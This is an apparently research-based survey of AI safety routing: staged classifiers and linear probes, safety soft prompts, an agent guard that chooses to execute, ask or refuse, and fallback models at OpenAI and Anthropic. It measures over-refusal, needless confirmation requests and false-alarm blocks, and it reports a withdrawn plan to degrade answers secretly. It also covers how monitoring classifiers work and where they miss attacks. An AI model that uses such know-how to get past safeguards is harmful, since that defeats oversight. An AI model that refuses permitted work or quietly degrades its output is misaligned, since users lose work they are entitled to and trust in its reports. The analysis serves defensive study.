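Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The screen flags 98% of the harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones, a total of 980 + 39,960 = 40,940, so the second filter runs on 4.1% of requests. The second filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests it checks and 1% of the harmless ones, which stops 931 harmful requests and about 400 harmless ones. Of the 69 harmful requests that get through, the screen misses 20 and the second filter misses 49.

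| Invented case | Requests the second filter inspects | Harmful requests stopped (of 1,000) | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen flags 98% of harmful, 4% of harmless | 40,940 | 931 | 400 |
| Screen flags 99.5% of harmful, 10% of harmless | 100,895 | 945 | 999 |
| No screen | 1,000,000 | 950 | 9,990 |

The last line assumes that the second filter errs equally often on all harmless requests. It would probably err less often on those the screen would have cleared, since most of them are easy, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller than the table shows.

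Making the screen more sensitive, as in the second line, stops 14 more harmful requests but blocks about 600 more harmless ones. Ignoring any extra computing, this is worthwhile if letting one harmful request through is worse than blocking 42 harmless ones. The answer may differ between weapons and rude jokes, so one service might reasonably run several screens with different thresholds.

The saving depends largely on how much the screen costs. If the screen costs a third as much per request as the second filter, the staged system costs 37% as much as running the second filter on every request, and if the screen costs a hundredth as much, that falls to 5%.

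#### Anthropic's staged classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has developed its safeguards in much the same way. Its first system had one classifier for requests and another for answers, both trained on synthetic examples that Anthropic generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that this system increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from the company's chat service.

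Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It is designed to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the request and the answer together and checks the answer repeatedly as the model writes it. This was harder to defeat but used about 50% more compute than the original two.

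They then put a smaller exchange classifier in front of it, which uses about a third as much compute. The small classifier checks all traffic and passes roughly 10% on to the large one. The two together used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from an updated version of the large classifier, which by itself used three times less compute, and the two-stage setup contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the compute still used.

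The production system therefore uses an even cheaper screen, a *linear probe*. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up, so it reuses work that the model has already done. For token t, with activations ψₜ, it estimates the probability of harm as

σ(W · ψₜ + b),

where W and b are learned and σ is the logistic function. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the score inside the brackets over a window of consecutive tokens, so that one odd token cannot make a whole conversation look harmful. Each training conversation has a single label, harmful or not, even though the probe has to give a verdict at every token.

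When the probe flags a conversation, a second stage combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system uses 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and 8 times less than the staged version without probes. Since the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than Anthropic's original pair, the new system would use about 27 times less than a system like that pair.

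In a trial that ran on live traffic without affecting users, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those may have been harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. The figure does not measure how many harmful requests the system missed.

Evidence about misses comes from people paid to break the system. In more than 1,700 hours, none of them found a method that made the model answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The earlier staged version had also withstood such a test, but experts outside the bounty program later found ways to defeat it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

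#### Letting the screen decide clear cases

In Google DeepMind's version, the screen can make more decisions on its own. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use a probe with two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system treats a request as safe if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if its score is above the upper one. It uses a language model only when the score falls between the two.

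Consulting the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 8% of requests gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. The error measure gave most weight to false alarms. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Like an ordinary cascade such as Anthropic's, this system can lower the number of false alarms but never catches a request that the screen has cleared. Because it uses two thresholds, Flash also doesn't check a harmless request that the probe scores very high.

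The main difficulty is distribution shift. Probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones, where the harmful part may be a few lines among thousands. Using the highest score anywhere in the text instead of an average helped. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter. Google has used the findings in probes that now protect Gemini.

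### Adding safety instructions only where they are needed

When a request looks risky, there is often a more useful response than blocking it, though blocking is simplest. For example, someone who asks how to carry out a cyberattack could get advice on preventing one. *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that adds safety instructions to risky requests and leaves the others alone. The instructions are *soft prompts*, learned lists of numbers that the model processes like words but that people can't read as text.

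HiRoute uses a small router to estimate, from the model's internal representation of a request, the probability that the request is safe. If this exceeds 0.95, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, HiRoute adds two soft prompts. One is the same for every risky request and sets a general safety boundary. The other is a mixture of four prompts, for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence, weighted in proportion to the router's scores for those categories. If a request about stolen bank details scored 0.9 for cybercrime, 0.5 for economic crime, 0.6 for privacy and 0 for violence, the weights would be 45%, 25%, 30% and 0%.

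Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested HiRoute on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The safety rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model's answer gives no real help with the harm, averaged over three benchmarks. Over-refusal is the share of requests the model refuses on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Safety rate, no safety prompts | Safety rate, HiRoute | Over-refusal, no safety prompts | Over-refusal, HiRoute |
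|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 93.2% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.8% | 97.7% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 40.2% | 94.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |

The closest competing method on Mistral, which applies one defensive prompt to every request, reached a safety rate of 91.5% but refused 40.5% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.4 rated the safety and helpfulness of the answers, and the researchers checked only 20 of its judgments by hand, so small differences between methods mean little, but a 38-point difference in over-refusal is too large to dismiss for that reason.

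The choice between risk categories contributed much less to safety than the choice of whether to intervene. On Mistral, mixing the category prompts in equal proportions gave a safety rate of 65.2%, and letting the router set the proportions raised this to 69.8%. Adding the shared prompt raised it to 93.2%. The category prompts mainly improved the quality of safe answers. In a separate test, the mixture of category prompts scored 7.4 out of 10 for helpfulness, while the shared prompt alone scored 5.3.

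This supports using a general safeguard alongside specialised ones. A request that fits none of the four categories still gets the shared prompt, whereas RouteGuard has no general filter to fall back on when it picks the wrong expert.

HiRoute can still skip its safeguards by mistake. In separate tests, its routers recognised between 80% and 89% of harmful requests. The threshold of 0.95 should catch some of the others, because any request rated less than 95% likely to be safe is treated as risky. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 reduced Mistral's safety rate on one benchmark from 95.0% to 82.0%, and raised its score on school mathematics from 48.0% to 50.5%. The mathematics score presumably rose because some harmless problems fall below the 0.95 threshold and trigger the safeguards unnecessarily.

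Chen, Zhao and colleagues train the router on labels that say whether a request is harmful and which categories it belongs to. They train the soft prompts differently, on about 2,200 pairs of answers in which one is safe and helpful and the other is unsafe or poor. The method, *direct preference optimisation*, adjusts the prompts to maximise the logarithm of

1 / (1 + e^(−β(Δ − Δ₀))).

Δ is the log of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's when the model has the soft prompts, and Δ₀ is the same log-ratio without them. The constant β is 0.1. The formula uses the same logistic function as the Bradley-Terry model, with these log-ratios in place of scores. The preference pairs determine what the safeguard does to an answer, but the decision to use it is learned entirely from ordinary labels.

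### Acting, asking or refusing

An agent may delete a file or send money, and such mistakes can be harder to undo than a bad answer. Whether an action is right can also depend on what the user wants. If a user requests a legitimate payment but leaves out the amount, a filter that only distinguishes safe from unsafe has no suitable label for it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a guard model with 4 billion parameters to decide, before each action, whether to execute it, ask the user, or refuse. The model reads the user's task, the steps so far, the proposed action and any notes on the user's preferences.

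The training labels follow a list of fourteen patterns. The guard should execute plain look-ups and small, contained changes. It should ask when an important detail is missing, when it is unclear who authorised the action, or when two files have the same name. It should refuse to steal credentials, leak data or destroy audit records, whatever the user says. Two language models labelled each action, and the researchers decided the cases where the models disagreed. The researchers also checked the whole test set and report 92% human agreement on its labels.

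The guard gives each option a probability, p(execute), p(ask) and p(refuse). If refusal is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it computes

q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

and executes the action if q is at least a threshold τ. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, q is 0.625, so the guard asks the user if τ is 0.65 and acts if τ is 0.60. An operator can change τ without retraining.

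The rule is flawed because it ignores the probability of refusal unless refusal is the most probable option. Suppose the guard assigns probabilities of 0.50 to executing an action, 0.05 to asking the user and 0.45 to refusing. Then q is 0.91, so the guard executes the action even though refusal is almost as probable. The guard would be safer if it asked the user whenever the probability of refusal was substantial.

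The main results use a τ of 0.68, which Chen, Hu and Wang chose on the test data. As a check, they also chose τ on separate development data, which gave 0.65 and nearly identical results. *Over-asking* means asking about an action that the guard should execute without asking, and *under-asking* means executing an action that it should ask about.

| Guard | Accuracy | Refusals made when needed | Over-asking | Under-asking |
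|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, τ = 0.68 | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Safety Sentry, τ = 0.65 | 91.1% | 92.7% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 52.0% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| Same 4B model before training | 52.0% | 56.1% | 23.0% | 47.0% |

The large commercial models had no training on these labels, so part of the gap between them and Safety Sentry comes from Safety Sentry having learned the researchers' rules about when to ask. The email service, which Chen, Hu and Wang kept out of training, allows a fairer comparison. Safety Sentry scored 85.4% on it and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8%, a difference of nine actions out of 198. But Safety Sentry asked before 16.5% of the actions it should have executed without asking, compared with 11.5% for Claude.

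Needless questions add up over a long task. At the rate of 5.1%, an agent that takes 20 harmless steps has about a 65% chance of interrupting the user at least once, if the errors are independent. At 16.5%, it would interrupt more than three times on average. Human factors researchers have long warned that people who get too many confirmation requests begin to approve them without thinking, so asking too often can undermine the protection. The guard's checks also took 1.57 seconds per step, on top of the agent's own 3.75 seconds.

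The best threshold, meaning the one with the lowest sum of over-asking and under-asking, was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Treating users differently can also make sense. One part of the test used pairs of identical actions where a note about the user changed the right decision, for example because the user had already approved that kind of routine change. With the notes, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. When the notes were outdated or contradictory, Safety Sentry's accuracy dropped to 81%.

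### Could preferences teach the choice?

None of these systems learns which safeguard to use from pairwise preferences. SafeRoute learns from records of which guard was right, while RouteGuard and HiRoute's router learn from categories of harm. The probes learn from text labelled harmful or harmless, and Safety Sentry learns from examples labelled with the correct one of three decisions. Chen, Hu and Wang considered preference methods but chose ordinary labels because there are only three decisions and the labels were already good.

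An operator could collect suitable comparisons by having people vote between two responses to the same request, one produced with a safeguard and one without. On harmless requests, the votes would show how much the safeguard worsens the answer. They would be much less informative about harm. If one request in a thousand were harmful, only about a thousand of a million votes would be on harmful requests. The voters also wouldn't include the people whom a harmful answer might hurt.

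Trained reviewers could compare the responses under written safety rules instead, but it would be more useful for them to say whether each response breaks the rules.

Preferences are better suited to choosing among responses that are all safe, such as a short refusal, an explanation of the risk and an offer of lawful help. They could also help an agent learn how often a particular user wants to be asked for approval. The user's past approvals are an obvious source of data, but a poor one if the user has stopped reading the requests.

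## How do AI services in use switch models and safeguards?

Many people first used a router in August 2025, when OpenAI built one into ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic have since also switched models automatically as a safeguard when a request looks dangerous. Most public information about these systems comes from the companies that run them.

### ChatGPT's router

By July 2025, paying ChatGPT users could choose among seven models, and many struggled to pick the right one, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tests router that automatically selects ChatGPT model*. OpenAI automated much of that choice when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. It chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the answer needs tools, and any explicit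 request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models take over.

OpenAI says it continuously trains the router on when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness. The last two resemble the votes and answer keys described earlier. A switch is a less direct signal, because someone who gets a quick answer and then selects the reasoning model was probably dissatisfied, but the switch doesn't show whether the second model did any better. OpenAI's description omits how it weighs these signals, which matters because people sometimes prefer the less accurate answer.

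OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025) recorded that there was no notice period, and that old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5 and those with the reasoning model o3 opened in GPT-5-Thinking. Fortune (2025) reported that users mourned models they had treated as friends or therapists, developers complained of worse performance, and many people blamed the router. Many had also assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. Because the router arrived just as the old models disappeared, the complaints are poor evidence of how well it chose models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again.

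#### Conversations about distress

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI said its tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

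Users of GPT-4o objected when OpenAI began testing a system that switches models in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. He said that the system switches models temporarily, for individual messages, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask, but he did not promise to notify users who don't ask.

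In early October, OpenAI updated its default model to respond better to users in distress. It then announced that its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, handled messages showing distress as well as the reasoning model did. According to DigitPatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*, ChatGPT now sent these messages to the fast model, even in conversations with the reasoning model. About a month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would send them to the reasoning model.

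OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that the update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. OpenAI published its evaluations in *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The percentage describes the quality of the updated model's responses, not how often the router recognises a person in distress or wrongly identifies someone as distressed.

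#### The withdrawal for free users

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and cheap Go plan to the reasoning model, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. Their requests went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default, but they could still select reasoning from a menu. The stated aim was to maximise choice, according to the release note reproduced in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*.

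The magazine WIRED reported a different explanation. According to a summary of its article, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but also reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because users preferred fast answers to better ones. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

If that account is right, the router had given too little weight to waiting time. But reasoning models also cost more to run, so the change saved OpenAI money, and Gizmodo's headline presents it as a saving. The reported figures don't show how much OpenAI was motivated by users' preferences and how much by savings, or how often reasoning improved the answers that free users received.

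OpenAI's note covered only switching for reasoning, so it doesn't show that the company stopped redirecting conversations about distress. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT on 13 February. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers had the model selector at that point. OpenAI had planned from the start to merge the fast and reasoning models into one, which would leave less for a router to do. It is unclear how much of the 2025 router remains in October 2026.

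### Handing suspected misuse to a weaker model

A *fallback model* answers when a safeguard keeps the first-choice model from doing so. The choice of fallback depends on what would make an answer dangerous. For conversations about suicide, where a careless answer could do harm, OpenAI first chose the model that reasoned more. Developers choose a model that is worse at hacking for requests to break into a computer, because a competent answer would help the user do it.

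A false alarm does less harm when the safeguard falls back to a weaker model than when it refuses the request. In the invented request to find a fault in a program, the strong model succeeds 90% of the time and the weak one 50%. A mistaken fallback therefore lowers the user's chance of success from 90% to 50%, while a mistaken refusal lowers it to zero.

OpenAI adopted this approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in early 2026 and the first it treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords.

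At first, OpenAI applied the checks mostly to accounts. An affected developer could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that verifies people's identities and lets companies request access for whole teams. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. This matters to legitimate users because a mistaken judgement about an account can affect programming work unrelated to security.

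The developer's request logs include the name of the model that answered. When OpenAI published the page, the newest test version of its command-line program also showed a notice, and the company promised to add notices to its other programs within days. Users can report false alarms.

OpenAI expected the measure to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no false-alarm rate. Real misuse is rare, so most of the affected traffic could still be false alarms.

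OpenAI has continued to base access on identity for later models. According to OpenAI, what GPT-5.5 would answer depended on the user's level of access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* describes newer tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and lists hardware security keys among what approved individuals should check. Two people can therefore send the same request and get different treatment.

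### Anthropic's fallback models

Anthropic's first plan for Claude Fable 5, which was released on 9 June 2026, included a hidden safeguard. If a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, the system would give a worse answer without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics objected that researchers could no longer benchmark the model reliably, and some said the secrecy made it hard to trust any of the company's models.

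Anthropic yielded to the objections the next day and said it would instead openly send such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, an earlier version of the card described the original safeguard. To illustrate the objection about benchmarking, suppose a hidden safeguard lowered the success rate from 80% to 50% on a tenth of a benchmark's questions. The score would fall by 3 points, and a researcher would attribute the loss to the model.

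Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the fallbacks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The table shows what happens when a classifier flags a request.

| Reason for the flag | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could serve good or harmful ends | no fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Opus 5 answers |
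| A few tasks in building advanced language models | no fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | blocked | blocked |

The fallback depends on both the subject and the model. Opus 5 can answer the biology questions that Opus 5.5 is not allowed to, because Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 more capable in that field. The fallback model has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

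It is less clear how much ordinary security work this affects. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's page describes a narrower rule, under which users can still use Opus 5.5 to scan source code for weaknesses, sort through security problems and write secure programs. Penetration testing, where a company hires someone to attack its own systems, may trigger the fallback.

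The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. So a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious, for example by asking the model to summarize a folder that contains a report on malicious software.

After a switch, the user sees a notice, and the new answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, whereas ChatGPT's switches in 2025 were temporary. If the user does change it back, the flagged request may trigger another fallback because it is still in the conversation. A false alarm on the third message of a twenty-message conversation could therefore leave the weaker model to write 18 answers. If the user turns automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

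Developers who call Claude from their own software have to set up fallback models themselves. Without them, a blocked request returns a success code, with refusal given as the stop reason in a separate field, so a program that checks only for errors could miss the block. According to the documentation for Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer can list up to three fallback models, which the service tries in order. It does so only when a safety classifier blocks the request.

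#### How often are the alarms false?

Anthropic's help page gives no false-alarm rates, but its billing rules indicate how they compare between categories. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output if the reason is biology, language model development or reasoning extraction. It says this is because these categories have its lowest false-alarm rates. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, so their false-alarm rate is presumably higher.

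In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports choosing a temporarily wider safety margin for cyber requests while it works on false alarms. It also states that its classifiers for a related model, Fable 5.1, will continue to block some harmless uses. The Opus 5.5 card reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests, but classifier blocks are separate from the model's own refusals, so a user could still have many harmless requests blocked.

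The best available numbers measure how often the classifiers are triggered. According to Zvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic claimed that the classifiers on Opus 5 would trigger 85% less often than before, and the rate on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. The second figure supports the first, but neither is a false-alarm rate. A classifier can trigger less often because it makes fewer mistakes, because its rules have become more permissive, or because it misses more attacks. Anthropic says false alarms have fallen a lot, but outsiders would need results on labeled harmless and harmful requests to check this.

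#### What "with fallback" means in a ranking

Fallbacks complicate comparisons between models. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, gave "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)" a score of 60 on its Intelligence Index. In September, it listed Claude Opus 5.5 as "max with fallback", where "max" is the effort setting. The Opus 5.5 score is for a combination of models, because another model answers when a classifier blocks Opus 5.5. Under Anthropic's rules, that model could be Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, depending on the subject.

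Suppose that in a test, the main model succeeds on 80% of the tasks it is allowed to answer, and the fallback succeeds on 60% of the rest.

| Share of tasks blocked | Score with fallback | Score if every block counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 76% |
| 42% | 71.6% | 46.4% |

When blocks are rare, the label hardly affects the score. At the 42% block rate reported for the earlier classifiers on FrontierBench, the fallback model would account for more than a third of the successes. Neither score would measure what the main model could do without its safeguards. The score with the fallback is more useful to an ordinary customer, as long as their requests trigger the classifiers about as often as the test does.

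In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task at $2.75 for Fable 5 with fallback and $1.80 for Opus 4.8 alone. If some of the Fable tasks went to Opus 4.8, the $2.75 average mixes the prices of both models.

### An open system: vLLM Semantic Router

An operator can also run a router whose rules are open to inspection. vLLM is a free program for running language models, and its developers have built a router to go with it. The first version sorted each prompt into one of 14 subjects and picked a model for it. vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025) explains that a subject label alone could not express what companies needed. For example, it cannot record that a medical question contains a patient's name.

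The current design, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, describe, works in three stages.

1. The router computes *signals* about the request. There are thirteen types, including its subject, language, length and difficulty, who sent it, and whether it contains personal data or an attempt to defeat the model's safety rules. Each rule for a signal returns a yes or no and a confidence between 0 and 1.
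2. The router combines the signals using rules that the operator has written with AND, OR and NOT. Several rules may match, in which case it follows the one with the highest priority or the greatest confidence.
3. The matching rule supplies a list of permitted models and a set of safeguards. The router runs the safeguards that belong before the answer, picks a model from the list, and then runs any checks on the answer itself.

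A hospital might require that any health question containing personal data stay on its own computers. If a doctor asks for a summary of a named patient's blood test, the signals for health and personal data both match, so the router removes the patient's details and chooses between the two models that the hospital runs itself. It excludes cloud models, even if one is expected to give a much better answer. The rule is a constraint on harm of the kind described earlier, so the router balances quality against cost only among the models the rule allows.

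The simplest signals take less than a millisecond to compute, while those that need a neural network take 10 to 120 milliseconds. The router skips any type of signal that no rule uses and computes the rest in parallel, so the delay should be close to that of the slowest one. It checks an answer for invented facts only if a first filter decides that the question calls for facts. A second model then looks for unsupported words in the answer, and a third explains what is wrong with them.

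Operators choose safeguards separately for each rule. In the version released in January 2026, vLLM (2026) made the checks for personal data and for attacks on safety rules optional in this way. Liu and colleagues give the example of skipping personal data checks on programming requests but enforcing them for customer support. Skipping checks saves work, but the safeguard then depends on classifying the request correctly. If the router mistakes a customer's complaint for a programming question, personal data in it may go unchecked.

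vLLM's *From Text to Multimodal Routing* (2026) warns that a wrong signal can send a request to the wrong model or skip a safeguard. A signal computed from images could even be reversed, with high scores where they should be low. The router would then consistently make the wrong choice with high confidence, and its logs would look normal. The logs show which rule the router applied, but an operator needs independently labeled requests to check whether that rule should have applied.

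Companies sell similar systems. Snowflake, which hosts data for businesses, announced a router in August 2026 that picks from models a customer's administrators have approved. Business Today reports Snowflake's claims that the router weighs quality against cost, respects restrictions on where data may go, and shows which model handled each request. The article adds that a cheaper model may not lower the overall cost if its answers need a lot of reworking.

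### Triggers, overrides, notices and evidence

The table compares the five main cases. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic rest on the companies' own descriptions unless marked otherwise.

| System | What triggers the switch | Who can override it | What the user sees | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's choice between fast and reasoning models | Type and complexity of the conversation, tools, explicit wishes | The user, by asking for more thought or selecting a model | Many users thought GPT-5 was one model (press report) | Description of the signals; usage figures (press report) |
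| ChatGPT, distress | Signs of distress or a sensitive topic | OpenAI; the user's choice of model does not prevent it | The active model's name, if the user asks | Evaluations of the updated model's answers |
| OpenAI, suspected cyber misuse | Classifiers for suspicious activity | Users whom OpenAI has verified | Model name in logs, notices in some programs | An expected "very small portion" of traffic, with no false-alarm rate |
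| Anthropic's fallbacks | Classifiers on everything the model reads | Verified organisations, for some models; other users can only choose a pause | A notice and a label on the answer | Which categories have the fewest false alarms; how often classifiers trigger |
| vLLM Semantic Router | Rules that the operator writes | The operator | Depends on the operator | Program code, classifiers and a technical paper |

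Users have much more say over switches that affect quality or speed than over safety switches. Someone who finds an answer too shallow can ask for more thought, and can usually judge whether the wait was worthwhile. A safety switch has to work even against the user's wishes, because an attacker would override it if they could. Checking identities is a compromise, but it favours people who work for established organisations, and an independent researcher with the same honest purpose may find it harder to qualify. Verification also doesn't yet help everyone who qualifies. According to Anthropic's page, its program for cybersecurity professionals excludes Opus 5.5, although the company plans to extend access.

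A notice of a switch lets users judge the answer knowing which model wrote it, report a mistake or take the work elsewhere. An attacker can also learn from the notice that a classifier has detected something, which is the main argument for keeping a switch secret. Anthropic's reversal in June 2026 shows how much honest users dislike that secrecy. Anthropic now notifies users of every fallback, whereas OpenAI's 2025 reply about distress left it to users to ask.

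None of the three developers has published a false-alarm rate for its safety switch, but outsiders can try to measure one. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by seconds0, sent harmless exam questions to Fable 5 and used Opus 4.8 as a control. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so any measured rate applies only to the time of the test. Understanding AI saw such a change when the question "What is protein?" caused a switch to the weaker model one day and got a normal answer soon afterwards. Even a published rate would therefore need a date and the classifier version.

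## How much does routing save, and how far is it from the best possible choice?

Companies that automatically switch between models publish little information for comparing their routers. Researchers compare routers on a benchmark, using a method called *replay evaluation*. They run every model in a pool once on every question, grade the answers, and store each grade and cost in a table. To test a router, they let it read the questions and pick models, then look up the stored result for each pick. Testing another router costs almost nothing because no model has to run again, and researchers judge every router on the same recorded answers. They can also use the table to calculate the scores of the best fixed model and the per-request oracle.

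*RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind, with more than 405,000 recorded outcomes. Each of its eleven models answered roughly 37,000 questions on common sense, general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and conversation. The strongest of these models is GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

### Savings on a larger benchmark

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains about 390,000 answers from 33 newer models on 21 datasets. The models are split into a pool of 20 small open models, with about 7 billion parameters each, and a pool of 13 flagship models that differ widely in ability and price. The study tested nine published routers and the commercial router of OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models.

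GPT-5 was the best fixed model in the flagship pool. The best router's average accuracy was 4% higher than GPT-5's in relative terms, so if GPT-5 averaged 65%, the router would average 67.6%. The largest saving by a router that at least matched GPT-5's accuracy was 31.7%. Several routers did no better than GPT-5, and neither *Hybrid LLM* nor *FrugalGPT* could save much without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but it chooses from its own list of models, so poor choices may not be the only reason.

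The 31.7% saving is well below the 68% that Ong and colleagues' figures imply for MT Bench, but Ong and colleagues' routers had to recover only 80% of the gap between two models. Li and colleagues chose both the best fixed model and each router's best setting after seeing the results. The first choice works against the routers, and the second works in their favour.

A router called Avengers-Pro did best overall. At almost every cost level, no single model or other router was more accurate. It groups similar requests, much like Jitkrittum and colleagues' method. Its developers had claimed in *Beyond GPT-5* (2025) that it performed 7% better than GPT-5 at a comparable cost, but the later benchmark gives a more modest result. Several of the developers also helped build that benchmark, so a test by an unconnected group would be useful.

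When choosing among the small models, the leading routers were almost equally accurate, even though some use neural networks and one simply groups similar requests. Replacing the embedding model with much weaker ones made no significant difference. Adding models to the pool helped less and less, and a small pool of the most accurate models had a better oracle score than a random pool of the same size.

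### Why routers send nearly everything to one model

Many routers let the operator set a maximum price per request, then pick the model with the highest predicted score within that limit. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, found that as the limit rises, these routers send more requests to the most expensive model. On RouterBench, several of them sent nearly every request to GPT-4. An oracle that chose the cheapest of the models tied for best on each request used GPT-4 less than 20% of the time. Moslem and Kelleher call this overuse of the most expensive model *routing collapse*.

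On RouterBench, 94.7% of requests ended in a tie between at least two equally good models at different prices. Picking the more expensive one wastes money but doesn't lower the accuracy score, so a table of accuracies doesn't show the mistake.

To find out why routers keep making it, Lai and colleagues split each model's predicted score into two parts,

Sᵢ(x) = S̄ᵢ + rᵢ(x),

where S̄ᵢ is model i's average score over all requests and rᵢ(x) is the adjustment for request x. Suppose an expensive model averages 0.85 and a cheap one 0.80. On an easy request that both will answer correctly, a perfect predictor would give both a score of 1. A real one stays close to the averages and might predict 0.88 and 0.84. The expensive model wins by 0.04, and it wins by a similar margin on thousands of other easy requests. Once the price limit is high enough to allow the expensive model, nothing in the rule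 favours the cheap one.

The researchers checked this with artificial scores. When they added only random errors, the expensive model won about half of the ties. When they also gave each model a small bonus in line with its average ability, the expensive model won 79.3% of the ties on RouterBench and between 68% and 78% on three other benchmarks. When they assigned the same bonuses to models at random, the figure returned to about half. Uncertainty about individual requests therefore makes a router inconsistent, but the router overspends only when its scores consistently favor the expensive model.

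Trained routers showed the same pattern. A nearest-neighbour router chose the expensive model in 78.8% of these cases. Using only the average part of its scores raised this to 94.8%, and using only the adjustments lowered it to about half. Enlarging the neighbourhood made the router choose the expensive model more often, because averaging over more requests brings each prediction closer to the model's overall average. The routers also overspent on the requests they were trained on, so unfamiliar requests are not the main cause.

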